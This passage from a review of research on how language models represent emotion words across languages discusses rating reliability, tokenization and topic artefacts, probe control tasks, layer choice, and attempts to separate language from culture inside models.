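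Translation problems are an unlikely explanation, although the 25 people who first translated the 57 English concepts agreed only about two-thirds of the time. A poor translation would make the Korean and English speakers disagree more. But the models were given the same Korean words as the Korean speakers, so a model that used those words as Koreans do should still have answered like the Korean speakers.

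However, the numbers are ratings that the models wrote, not measurements of their hidden states. A model might have a Korean arrangement of emotions internally but still draw on the English-language psychology in its training data when answering a psychologist's question about how similar emotions are. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 because the companies have not released the weights. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

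### How much of the difference is noise

Kwon and colleagues square the human correlation of 0.72, which gives 0.52, and conclude that the two groups do not share the other 48% of the variance. Some of that 48% must be noise, since a different group of English speakers would not give exactly the same averages either. The correlation one would expect between two such groups is the reliability of the ratings. The standard correction for noise is

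corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(English reliability × Korean reliability)

Kwon and colleagues don't report the reliabilities. If we assume both were 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.72 / 0.85 = 0.847. Its square is about 0.72, so the unshared variance would fall from 48% to 28%.

A reliability of 0.85 is probably slightly too low for the English ratings. Noise limits any correlation with a set of ratings to the square root of their reliability. Claude's correlation with the English speakers' ratings was 0.93, so the reliability of those ratings should be at least 0.93², or about 0.86. The best model reached only 0.77 with the Korean ratings, so there is no comparable evidence that they are reliable.

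This matters for the main result, because noisier Korean ratings would lower every model's correlation with Korean speakers. Suppose the reliability was 0.87 for English and 0.65 for Korean. A model that was equally close to the true opinions of both groups, and correlated at 0.88 with the English ratings, would then correlate with the Korean ones at

0.88 × √(0.65 / 0.87) = 0.76

That is almost exactly what Kwon and colleagues found. Each pair of emotions received about 16 English and 14 Korean ratings, so the number of ratings can't explain such a large gap in reliability, but careless answers could. On average, Korean speakers rated odd pairs such as envy and relaxedness or boredom and horror as moderately similar, and their ratings made nearly all the emotions look more connected. Kwon and colleagues take this as a feature of Korean emotion concepts, but a few people clicking at random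 in each group of 14 would have the same effect, because random clicks on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50. Splitting the Korean raters into two halves and correlating the halves would show how reliable the ratings are.

Switching the prompt from English to Korean moved both models away from the English speakers' ratings and towards the Korean speakers'. Noise in the ratings can't explain this shift, because the ratings are the same whichever language the prompt is in. The models have therefore learned something about how Korean speakers relate emotions. If both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.85, a model that perfectly matched Korean speakers would correlate at about 0.92 with their ratings and 0.78 with the English speakers'. By that standard, the Korean prompt moved the two models between a fifth and a third of the way to matching Korean speakers.

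A partial shift like this fits a weaker version of the English-centred view, in which English makes the representations of emotions in other languages more like its own without replacing what is specific to those languages.

### Why training might favor English

The most obvious cause is the amount of English in the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 was trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese. A model trained on so little Japanese may do best by linking Japanese words to concepts it has already learned from English.

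Researchers have looked for signs of this with the logit lens. A model's last step turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to earlier layers. In an example from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Llama 2 translates the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The last layer correctly gives 花, but the layers before it give the English word "flower".

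This suggests that English is some kind of intermediate step, but it is little evidence about how models represent emotions. The logit lens has to express every hidden state as a token, and an English token may just be the nearest one. If the lens gave "shame" for *vergüenza*, that would not show that the model also links *vergüenza* to guilt. A more useful experiment would apply the lens to stories about a theft and about a belch in a formal meeting, and test whether "shame" and "embarrassment" appear where English speakers would expect them or where Spanish speakers would.

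How much a model appears to rely on English internally also depends on the method used to measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the logit lens with a method that ignores words and checks which language's hidden states each hidden state most resembles. On the same hidden states, the logit lens made English look considerably more important. In translation tasks between other languages, English competed strongly with the source and target languages in Llama 2, less so in Aya-23, and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three models. Further training to follow instructions, which often relies heavily on English, made little difference.

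Reviews of this work also differ in emphasis. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that multilingual models use English as their default internal representation. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) mentions evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has concepts that belong to no particular language. Both could be right if languages share a representation that is biased towards English.

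Text that exists in several languages is another possible cause. Wikipedia has articles on the same topics in many languages, and Havaldar and colleagues argue that training on them makes a model's representations of those languages more similar, even if nobody intends it. Developers also translate English instructions and answers into other languages to train chatbots. A Spanish answer about frustration that was translated from English will probably describe what an English speaker means by "frustration".

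Some developers deliberately align languages. Havaldar and colleagues tested a relative of XLM-RoBERTa that was trained to map each English sentence and its translations to the same point. If "I feel frustrated" and its Spanish translation share a point, the model can't represent any difference between them. The arrangement of emotions in this model correlated with that in ordinary XLM-RoBERTa at 0.48 for English, but only 0.33 for Japanese, 0.28 for Spanish and 0.10 for Chinese.

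Better evidence that alignment causes a loss comes from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), which tested a single model, Gemma 3 12B, before and after alignment, using four methods and six languages. The tests included academic questions, whose answers should be the same everywhere, and everyday questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which number to call in an emergency. On average, all four methods made the model better at the academic questions and worse at the local ones. Local accuracy fell most, by 3.4 percentage points, with a method that trains the model to carry its English abilities over to other languages. That method raised academic accuracy by 1.9 points. Training on 6,000 machine-translated English conversations lowered local accuracy least, but raised academic accuracy by only 0.9 points.

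These questions are about facts, so the loss may be smaller or larger for emotions. Han and colleagues also found that culturally local knowledge was mostly in the deeper layers of Gemma and shared knowledge in the middle ones. Ries and colleagues took their lists of neighbours for Gemma from layer 24 of 48, so cultural differences between emotion words could be larger in deeper layers than the one they examined. Repeating the comparison there would take little work.

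### Newer models and models with less English

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the studies by Havaldar and colleagues or Kwon and colleagues on current models. The closest work is by Ries and colleagues, who studied Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3, and their results only partly support the English-centred view. English-derived valence scores were easier to recover than the original ones for French and Spanish, but not for Mandarin. The models also can't simply have copied English, because *frustrado* had different neighbours from "frustrated".

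If English-heavy training is the cause, models trained mostly on another language should not show the pattern. Zhong and colleagues tested this for ordinary words such as "music" and "principle", using Llama 2 and two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that is 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English. When the task was in Japanese, the logit lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp's. LLM-jp's middle layers showed more Japanese than English for Chinese, and the reverse for French. So the intermediate language depends on the training data, and a model can have more than one.

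Zhong and colleagues also asked the models questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers gave answers that fitted the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers corrected them. If emotions work in the same way, a model could represent *vergüenza* as English "shame" in its middle layers and as a more distinctly Spanish emotion in its later ones. Researchers who measured different layers would then reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

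Evidence about emotion is harder to find. Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch (2026), in *Emotional Lexicons*, asked models how strongly Russian speakers associate 1,800 nouns, such as "orphan" and "parking", with happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. On a five-point scale, the typical error was 1.15 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 0.93 for a version with extra Russian training. YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small model from Russia, had an error of 1.05, lower than the 1.16 for a version of Llama 3 almost nine times its size.

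Training on Russian clearly seems to help, but this doesn't show that the original models' mistakes came from English. Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch had no English ratings for comparison, and a model that rates every word half a point too high would have a large error even if it put the words in the right order. The extra training may therefore have taught the model how Russians use the scale as well as how they feel about the words. Russian training gave no clear advantage on a separate list of emotion words that linguists compiled, although those words are the most relevant to the English-centred view.

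*Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that EXAONE, which was trained on a great deal of Korean, lost the least accuracy when moving from English to Korean dialogues. Claude 3.5 was still more accurate in both languages.

Kwon and colleagues plan to test models trained mainly on Korean. EXAONE would be a good choice because its weights are public, so researchers could compare both its ratings and its hidden states for the 57 Korean words with both groups of speakers. If EXAONE matched the Korean speakers better and an English-heavy model of the same size did not, the training data would be the most likely reason. If EXAONE also matched the English speakers better, researchers would first need to check the Korean ratings.

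## The case that the differences are measurement artefacts

Unreliable ratings are one of several things that can produce a difference between languages unrelated to how people feel. English and Spanish texts also differ in spelling, quantity, subject matter and the websites they come from, all of which affect a model's hidden states. A sceptic can accept that models represent emotions somewhat differently across languages and still argue that a study can't attribute a difference to culture until it has ruled out these other explanations, and most studies have ruled out few of them.

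### Word pieces, training data and word frequency

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps most common English words whole and tends to cut words in other languages into more pieces. Even in English, Hollowell found that 31 of the 171 emotion words take more than one token in Gemma. If a tokenizer cuts both *desanimado* (discouraged) and *desesperado* (desperate) into pieces, with "des" first and "ado" last, the two words share those tokens. Ries and colleagues averaged over the pieces for their networks, which could make such words look more alike than their meanings are. For their probes they used only the last piece, which in Spanish may be little more than an ending.

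Researchers can detect tokenization artefacts by repeating the comparison with words that are single tokens in both languages, or by checking whether words that share tokens have unusually similar representations. Most of the Spanish neighbours of *frustrado* (frustrated) share its "-ado" ending, which may partly explain their similarity. Spelling can't be the whole explanation, though, because *enojado* (angry) has the same ending and isn't among them.

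Tests can also leave out the emotion word. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) describes tests on short clinical texts that convey an emotion without naming it. Across six models, accuracy at sorting texts into eight emotion categories was only 1–7% lower than with texts that contain emotion words. If a difference between languages still appears in such texts, it can't come from how the tokenizer splits the emotion word.

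Unequal training data can produce a larger false difference. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the similarity tables of 21 emotion categories in twelve small models from six families. Across five of the families, the tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, which correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. This model's hidden states nearly all point in the same direction, so the remaining differences between emotions are mostly noise, and Jeong does not conclude that the model has unusual emotion concepts.

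Within a single model, a language could seem different just because the model had little training text in it. It would then differ from every other language by about the same amount, whereas a cultural difference should leave it closer to some languages than to others. A more direct control is to split each language's passages into halves and compute a similarity table from each half. If the two Spanish tables hardly match each other, a poor match with English isn't evidence of a cultural difference. Rescaling the tables won't help because, as Jeong points out, subtracting a constant from a table or dividing it by a constant doesn't change its correlations with other tables.

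Word frequency can cause a similar problem within a language, because rare words appear in fewer contexts in a model's training data, so the model may represent them less precisely. Translations often differ in frequency, as pride words do in American and Chinese blogs. Hollowell found that frequency does not explain at which layer an emotion vector starts to favor its own word, but left open whether it explains why only some vectors favor clearly related words.

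Researchers can match the words on frequency, or check whether two neutral words with the same frequency gap, such as words for furniture, show the same difference. With pride, though, controlling for frequency may remove a real difference, since a reluctance to write about being proud could itself be cultural.

### What the texts are about

Emotion datasets in different languages rarely contain the same kind of text. The survey *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024) lists English collections of customer reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines, a Japanese collection of 17,000 social media posts, and a small collection of English and German poems. Anyone who compares the English reviews with the Japanese posts is comparing two genres as well as two languages.

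Even within one language, topics and emotions tend to go together. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, sorted six English collections by topic. In one of them, where people describe events that caused a given emotion, death went with sadness, accidents with fear, and alcohol and animals with disgust. A classifier trained on that collection scored 68 out of 100 on topics it had seen in training and 59 on a topic it hadn't. The average drop across the five collections with emotion labels was only 4 points, so topic influences these classifiers but is far from the only thing they learn.

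Holding out a topic, as Wegge and Klinger did, is a good control that would also work between languages. Deleting the words most typical of each topic is riskier. In one collection, it lowered the score on new topics from 69 to 54, presumably because some of those words also expressed the emotion.

A more radical worry is that emotion vectors represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that Anthropic's "desperate" vector may track having few options left, a situation that people describe in emotional language. Peiris is concerned with AI safety and doesn't discuss languages, but if the argument is right, a vector for "frustrated" partly represents the situations in the texts used to derive it. Reichman and colleagues limit this problem by using sentences rewritten to change the emotion while keeping the situation the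 same. A comparison of languages could also use the same set of situations for every language.

### An example with two kinds of forum

Suppose that English posts about frustration come from gaming forums and Spanish ones from unemployment forums, while the posts for all other emotion words come from a wide mix of sites. Suppose also that the model represents "frustrated" and *frustrado* as having exactly the same meaning.

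For simplicity, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is high in texts about lashing out and the second in texts about giving up. In both languages, the words for "angry" are at (1, 0), those for "discouraged" at (0, 1), and those for "frustrated" at (1, 1). Gamers shout at their screens and blame their teammates, so the gaming posts add 1 to the first number. People whose job applications go unanswered are more likely to write about giving up, so the unemployment posts add 1 to the second.

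The measured vector is then (2, 1) for "frustrated" and (1, 2) for *frustrado*. The cosine similarity to the anger word is 2/√5 = 0.89 in English and 1/√5 = 0.45 in Spanish. For the word meaning "discouraged", it is 0.45 in English and 0.89 in Spanish. English frustration therefore looks like a kind of anger, and Spanish frustration like a kind of discouragement. The human studies predict this pattern, but here the choice of forums alone produced it.

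Collecting posts on both topics in both languages would reveal the problem. The table gives the similarity to the anger word if only the topic affects it and if only the language does.

| (invented) | English, gaming | Spanish, gaming | English, unemployment | Spanish, unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the topic matters | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only the language matters | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

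A researcher with only English gaming posts and Spanish unemployment posts gets 0.89 and 0.45 under either explanation. Only the two middle columns can tell the two explanations apart.

Parallel texts, which have the same content in both languages, are another way to control for topic. If a translator puts the gaming posts into Spanish and *frustrado* moves close to *enojado*, the topic was responsible. Translation can also hide a real difference, because a translator may write *frustrado* where a Spanish gamer would have used a word for anger. Translating in both directions and comparing the results with original posts on the same topic would show how much translation distorts the comparison.

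The example depends on the frustration posts coming from a different source than the other Spanish posts. If every Spanish post came from unemployment forums, all the Spanish words would shift in the same direction, and subtracting the average for the language would remove most of the shift. A general difference between the websites is therefore less of a problem than one website supplying many of the passages for one emotion. Ries and colleagues took their passages from several websites and don't report results for each website, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

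Matching topics can remove part of the difference that researchers want to measure. This would happen if Spanish speakers say *frustrado* mostly when they are powerless because that is what the word means. Researchers should therefore report results with and without matching. A difference that disappears when the topics match may still be cultural, but it concerns when people use the word, and the model may represent the same situation identically in both languages.

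### Two story collections and two models

The clearest evidence of how much the choice of texts matters in practice comes from a replication published in June 2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues). It computed vectors for Anthropic's 171 emotions in two open models, the Swiss Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote 1,539 short stories, nine per emotion, and then read both its own stories and the other model's. This makes it possible to tell whether a result depends on the model reading the stories or on the stories themselves.

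For every layer, they correlated the main axis of the emotion vectors with human valence ratings and the next axis with arousal ratings. These are the highest correlations at any layer:

| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, Apertus reading | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence, Gemma reading | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal, Apertus reading | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Arousal, Gemma reading | 0.20 | 0.43 |

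The results for valence hardly depend on who wrote the stories, but the results for arousal do. Both models' arousal correlations were more than twice as high with Gemma's stories, possibly because those stories contain more signs of how worked up the characters are. If Gemma's stories had been in English and the others in Spanish, the same numbers would have looked like evidence that models represent arousal less clearly in Spanish.

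Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that the emotion space as a whole does not depend on the stories. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared layers within each collection and found similar patterns in both, but don't report comparing the two spaces directly. Each emotion also has only nine stories, so it appears with only a few of the 100 topics, and some of the difference between two emotion vectors may come from their topics.

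### From stories to faces

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (September 2026) makes the direct comparison, but only for the six basic emotions. Using three models that process both text and images, the researchers computed a set of emotion vectors from each of seven sources: three collections of stories, two of photographed faces, one of artificial portraits and one of artificial scenes.

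Similarity tables typically correlated at 0.95 when two models received the same source material, but at 0.66 when one model received two different sources. The choice of material changed the arrangement of emotions more than the choice of model did. With one of the face collections, disgust was close to happiness and fear was close to anger, while with the other, disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise. A study that used one collection for each of two cultures would have found a striking cultural difference that came entirely from the choice of material.

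The figure of 0.66 probably overstates the danger for studies that use only text. It includes comparisons of stories with photographs, and one unusual face collection accounts for much of the largest change. Six emotions also give only 15 pairs, so a few pairs can lower the correlation a lot.

The vectors partly carried over between text and images. For the same emotion in the same model, a vector from text and a vector from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. The researchers then found the rotation that best aligned the text vectors with the image vectors for five emotions, and applied it to the sixth. For the more typical face collection and the artificial images, this raised the similarity to between 0.29 and 0.53, always well above the similarity after shuffling the emotions. For the unusual face collection, only four of nine comparisons passed that test. Adding a text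 vector while a model processed a face also changed the emotion it named about as much as adding an image vector did.

Researchers could use the same control for languages. They could fit a rotation to English and Spanish vectors for emotions whose meanings agree, such as sadness and fear, and then check whether frustration is further from its translation than other held-out emotions are. For comparison, they should repeat the test with two English collections.

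### Translations and rating lists

A translated word list can produce a difference between languages because most emotion words have several reasonable translations. Even in the human ratings, *frustración* was closer to one ordinary Spanish word for anger than to the other. Researchers can control for this by running the analysis with every translation that native speakers accept. If two Spanish words for anger differ from each other as much as either does from English "anger", the gap between the languages is no larger than the uncertainty in translation.

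Rating lists can create apparent differences between languages because each list has its own raters, instructions and selection of words. Hollowell compared the arousal axis in Gemma with three English lists and got correlations of 0.67, 0.64 and 0.50. The model and its vectors were the same each time, so a gap of 0.17 between two languages could come from the lists alone. The lists also covered different numbers of emotions, which affects the correlations. When Hollowell recomputed the axes from random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43, and half of the sets gave values between 0.19 and 0.65.

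Ideally, speakers of each language would rate the same concepts with the same instructions. Where such ratings don't exist, researchers can at least compare only the concepts that all the lists cover. They can also use two English lists to see how much results can differ within one language.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

The random tags that Voita and Titov used to expose memorisation are an example of a control task, a check that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Every word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang compare a probe's accuracy on the real and the random tags, and call the difference selectivity:

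selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, was right 97.2% of the time on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's accuracy on real tags therefore provides little information about ELMo, since it learned random tags almost as well. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order of a model's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A ranking of languages by how well a model represents valence could also change if it were based on selectivity.

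Valence is a number and not a category, so it needs a slightly different version. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values, retrains the probe ten times, and calculates

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real values / average error on the shuffled values)

Comparing errors with those on shuffled scores also helps when the scores in two rating lists are spread out differently. Suppose the typical error is 0.10 in English and 0.08 in Spanish, so Spanish looks better. If the errors on shuffled scores are 0.25 and 0.20, the reduction is 60% in both languages, and Spanish looked better only because its scores lie closer together. For emotion words, researchers have to shuffle the scores between words, not between passages, so that memorising a word is as useful as it is with the real scores.

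*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions Hewitt and Liang's standard. Its probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by that standard, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper considers the explanation that hidden states may themselves contain what a random task requires, such as the identity of each word. Low selectivity is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely on its own.

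High selectivity rules out that a probe merely memorised words, but not that it relies on another property that is encoded in the hidden states and correlates with the label. In the forum example, a probe could use the topic to predict valence and still pass the control task easily.

A control from an unrelated field could be adapted for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it reach the right answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. For emotions, the controls would use websites in place of positions. A probe that beats a version trained on valence scores shuffled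 within each website must be using something other than the website.

### What a permutation test rules out

Permutation tests compare a result with the results produced by shuffled labels. A low p-value makes it unlikely that the words lined up by luck, but it does not rule out a systematic cause. Shuffling removes any artefact that goes along with the real labels, just as it would remove a cultural difference. In the forum example, every English post about frustration is about gaming and every Spanish one is about unemployment, so shuffling cannot separate language from topic. If the posts covered both topics in both languages, researchers could shuffle the language labels within each topic, and a low p-value would then be much stronger evidence of a cultural difference.

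### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

The last source of false differences is the researcher's own choices, such as which layers to compare. When Gemma-4-E4B read its own stories, the main axis correlated with valence at 0.83 at layer 16 but only 0.14 at layer 17. The overall arrangement of emotions changed little between the two layers, so van der Ben and colleagues think that the model still represents valence at layer 17, but no longer along the main axis. Even so, comparing English at layer 16 with Spanish at layer 17 would show a large but meaningless gap.

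Testing many layers also makes a false positive likely. If 40 layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Trying several cutoffs carries the same risk. One such cutoff is the share of a network's strongest links to keep before looking for groups, which Ries and colleagues set at 20%.

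Jeong's results suggest that such choices can matter a great deal. Two emotion spaces from the same model correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B when eight settings differed, including the layer, the number of prompts and the token at which the hidden state was read. The paper is inconsistent about whether numerical precision also differed, so the eight settings may not fully explain the low correlations. Even so, a correlation between two studies that used different settings provides almost no evidence about languages.

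Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing their choices in advance or making them on other data. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) chose the layer by how well it separated emotions in two datasets, then tested whether two Qwen models use those emotion directions to judge sentiment. Removing the directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the hidden states. On film reviews, the extra loss was only 0.66 and 0.57 points. The tweet results survived a correction for the number of tests, but none of the film review results did, so testing only on tweets would have led to more confidence than the evidence allows.

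Researchers who want to search all the layers can also take the best layer in every shuffle of the permutation test. The test then compares the real result with the best of 40 layers in each shuffle, rather than with an average layer.

### Can an artefact get the direction right?

Defenders of the language-specific view can reasonably reply that most artefacts are unlikely to produce differences that match those found in people. A tokenizer might move *frustrado* closer to anger or further away, but there is no reason to expect that shift to match what Spanish speakers say about slumped postures and loud voices. English, French and Spanish can be ranked by closeness to anger in six ways, and the models roughly reproduce the ranking found in people, which makes coincidence even less likely.

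But a match that had one chance in six of happening by luck is weak evidence, especially since Ries and colleagues knew the human findings beforehand. If researchers instead tested ten independent differences, each equally likely to go either way, nine or more would match the human direction by luck only about 1% of the time.

The reply fails completely when the artefact and the human finding have a common cause. Unemployed people have little power over their situation, and low power is what distinguishes *frustración* from English "frustration", so in the forum example the topic, rather than the word's meaning, produces a difference in the right direction. Human evidence taken from texts has the same weakness. Soriano and Ogarkova counted metaphors and synonyms in large text collections, and if Spanish newspapers write about frustration mainly in connection with unemployment, both the counts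 and the model will reflect it. Native speakers' ratings are safer because the raters judged the word itself, not a particular set of passages. A test of ten known differences should therefore take them from ratings and compare the models on texts with matched topics.

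## Whether a difference between languages is a difference between cultures

Ratings and matched topics could show that a model's English and Spanish emotion words differ in the same way as human speakers' do, but not whether the language or the culture causes the difference. Nearly every study in this field treats one language as one culture, yet Spanish is spoken in both Mexico and Spain, and English in the United States, India and Nigeria. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes that researchers rarely model culture directly and usually rely on a stand-in, such as a country, a language or a survey of values.

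Suppose a study compares English passages by Americans with Spanish passages by Mexicans and finds these similarities between the words for "frustrated" and "angry":

| (invented) | Americans | Mexicans |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in English | 0.80 | ? |
| Writing in Spanish | ? | 0.30 |

If only language matters, Mexicans writing in English would also get 0.80, and Americans writing in Spanish would get 0.30. If only culture matters, those two values would be swapped. A mixture of the two would fit equally well, because the gap of 0.50 is the sum of a language effect and a culture effect, and one number can't determine both. Collecting more passages from the same two groups makes the known values more precise but doesn't supply the missing ones. Adding French and Mandarin doesn't help either if each comes with its own culture, since every new language adds one measurement and two unknowns.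 No regression can separate the two effects with these data, and one that removes the effect of language, like the one Ries and colleagues used, may also remove the effect of culture.

### How much the language alone changes

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled in a table of this kind for factual knowledge. They turned 50 questions about everyday life into unfinished sentences, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and made versions about seven countries in seven languages. (They counted British and American English as two languages, and did the same for the Spanish of Spain and Mexico and the Korean of South and North Korea.) They then traced the paths of features inside Gemma 2 2B that contributed to each answer, and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

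Switching questions about the United States from American English to Spanish left an overlap of 0.02. Keeping the questions in American English but asking about Spain left an overlap of 0.19, and asking about the United Kingdom left 0.56. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores cultural knowledge mainly in paths that depend on the language.

That conclusion may be too strong, because two sentences in the same language share most of their words, while a sentence and its translation share almost none. Questions about chemistry might well show the same pattern and would have made a good control. Some overlaps between countries are also odd. In American English, questions about Spain overlapped with those about China at 0.43 but with those about the United Kingdom at only 0.19. Culture can hardly explain that, so the phrasing of the question sets probably affects the paths too. Still,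 if the language of a question changes the paths inside a model this much, a difference between English and Spanish emotion words could easily come from the language rather than the culture.

Changing the language of a prompt can also change the culture reflected in a model's answers. Jain and Chopra (*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, 2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice with no cultural content, in six languages. They translated the answers into English and used another model to label the cultural context. The second model matched most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. The translations may have kept traces of the original language, which would make the labeling easier. But if the result holds, a question in Hindi works partly like a statement that the user is Indian, and researchers who change the language of a prompt also change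 the implied culture.

One way to separate language from culture is to state the user's country in the prompt. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a design with four conditions, in which the prompt is in English or the local language and either includes a sentence such as "I am from India" or doesn't. If the English and local-language prompts that include the sentence get similar answers, the model is responding mainly to the stated country.

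Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, varied the country in a similar way and looked at hidden states. Their English prompts describe an everyday situation, such as a guest handing over a present, and add that it takes place in a particular country, such as Indonesia. For each country, they averaged the hidden states from just before the model answered. Countries that are close in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's values, also tended to have averages that were close. The correlation was 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 in Qwen 3.5 27B.

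A difference in language can't explain these correlations, but the situations might. Each country had its own set of situations, based on a description of its customs, so countries with similar customs also had similar texts. Measuring how the hidden state changes when the prompt names the country, instead of using the hidden state itself, would reduce this problem. The study is about norms and values, but researchers could easily use the same design for emotions.

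### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for separate parts of a model that handle culture. They studied the neurons in the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes each token on its own. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 such neurons. They first looked for language neurons, which are active mostly in one language, using Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

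For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language for which its value is above zero. Call these shares p₁ to p₆. Dividing each by their sum gives q₁ to q₆, which add up to 1. The neuron's activation entropy is

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₆ ln q₆)

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other five languages. The shares add up to 0.70, so q is 0.60/0.70 = 0.857 for Persian and 0.02/0.70 = 0.029 for each of the others. The entropy is 0.13 + 5 × 0.10, or about 0.64. A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in every language has the highest possible entropy, ln 6 = 1.79. Low entropy therefore means that a neuron is specific to a few languages. A neuron that is active on only 0.6% of Persian tokens and 0.02% of the tokens in each other language would have the same entropy as the first, 0.64, so the method also requires a minimum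 level of activity in at least one language.

Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then repeated the procedure, replacing Wikipedia with cultural texts from 69 datasets, which included proverbs, poems, survey answers about values and examples of polite speech. They removed each culture's language neurons from its culture neurons and called the remainder "pure" culture neurons.

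An average of 56.7% of the culture neurons in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B were pure. To test whether the pure neurons matter, Namazifard and Galke set them to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the pure neurons had about 76% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons. The effect was mostly limited to texts from the matching culture, and removing random neurons made almost no difference.

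The study again has one language per culture, so only the subtraction can separate language from culture. It removes the language of Wikipedia, which is only part of any language. Persian encyclopedia articles contain little slang and few sentences addressed to "you". A neuron for informal Persian verbs could therefore be inactive on Wikipedia and active on the cultural texts, and the method would count it as pure culture. Because of the cutoff, the method would also count a neuron that was just inside the lowest 1% on the cultural texts and just outside it on Wikipedia.

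The subtraction can also remove too much. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked at neurons that are highly active when a model answers a question in, for example, Chinese, but not when it answers the same question in English. These neurons tended to make up a larger share of the active neurons for questions about China than for questions about the United States. Neurons that look specific to Chinese may therefore partly reflect Chinese subject matter. Similarly, Persian Wikipedia presumably has more about Iran than German Wikipedia does.

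Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure neuron was shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the method selects neurons that respond unevenly to the six cultures, so it is very unlikely to find one that responds to all of them.

A later attempt to repeat the study on Gemma 3 12B had much less success. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found these numbers:

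| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
| Pure, as a percentage | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Across all six cultures, 51% of the neurons are pure, close to the original average, but two-thirds of these are Chinese and very few are Danish or German. Removing the pure neurons hardly changed perplexity and didn't noticeably lower scores on English questions about the cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are language neurons. They used a version of Gemma with extra training to follow instructions, whereas Namazifard and Galke used the base version, and some other settings may have differed. Even so, a neuron that holds knowledge of Iranian culture should affect the model's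 answers to English questions about Iran.

### Culture neurons found with English questions

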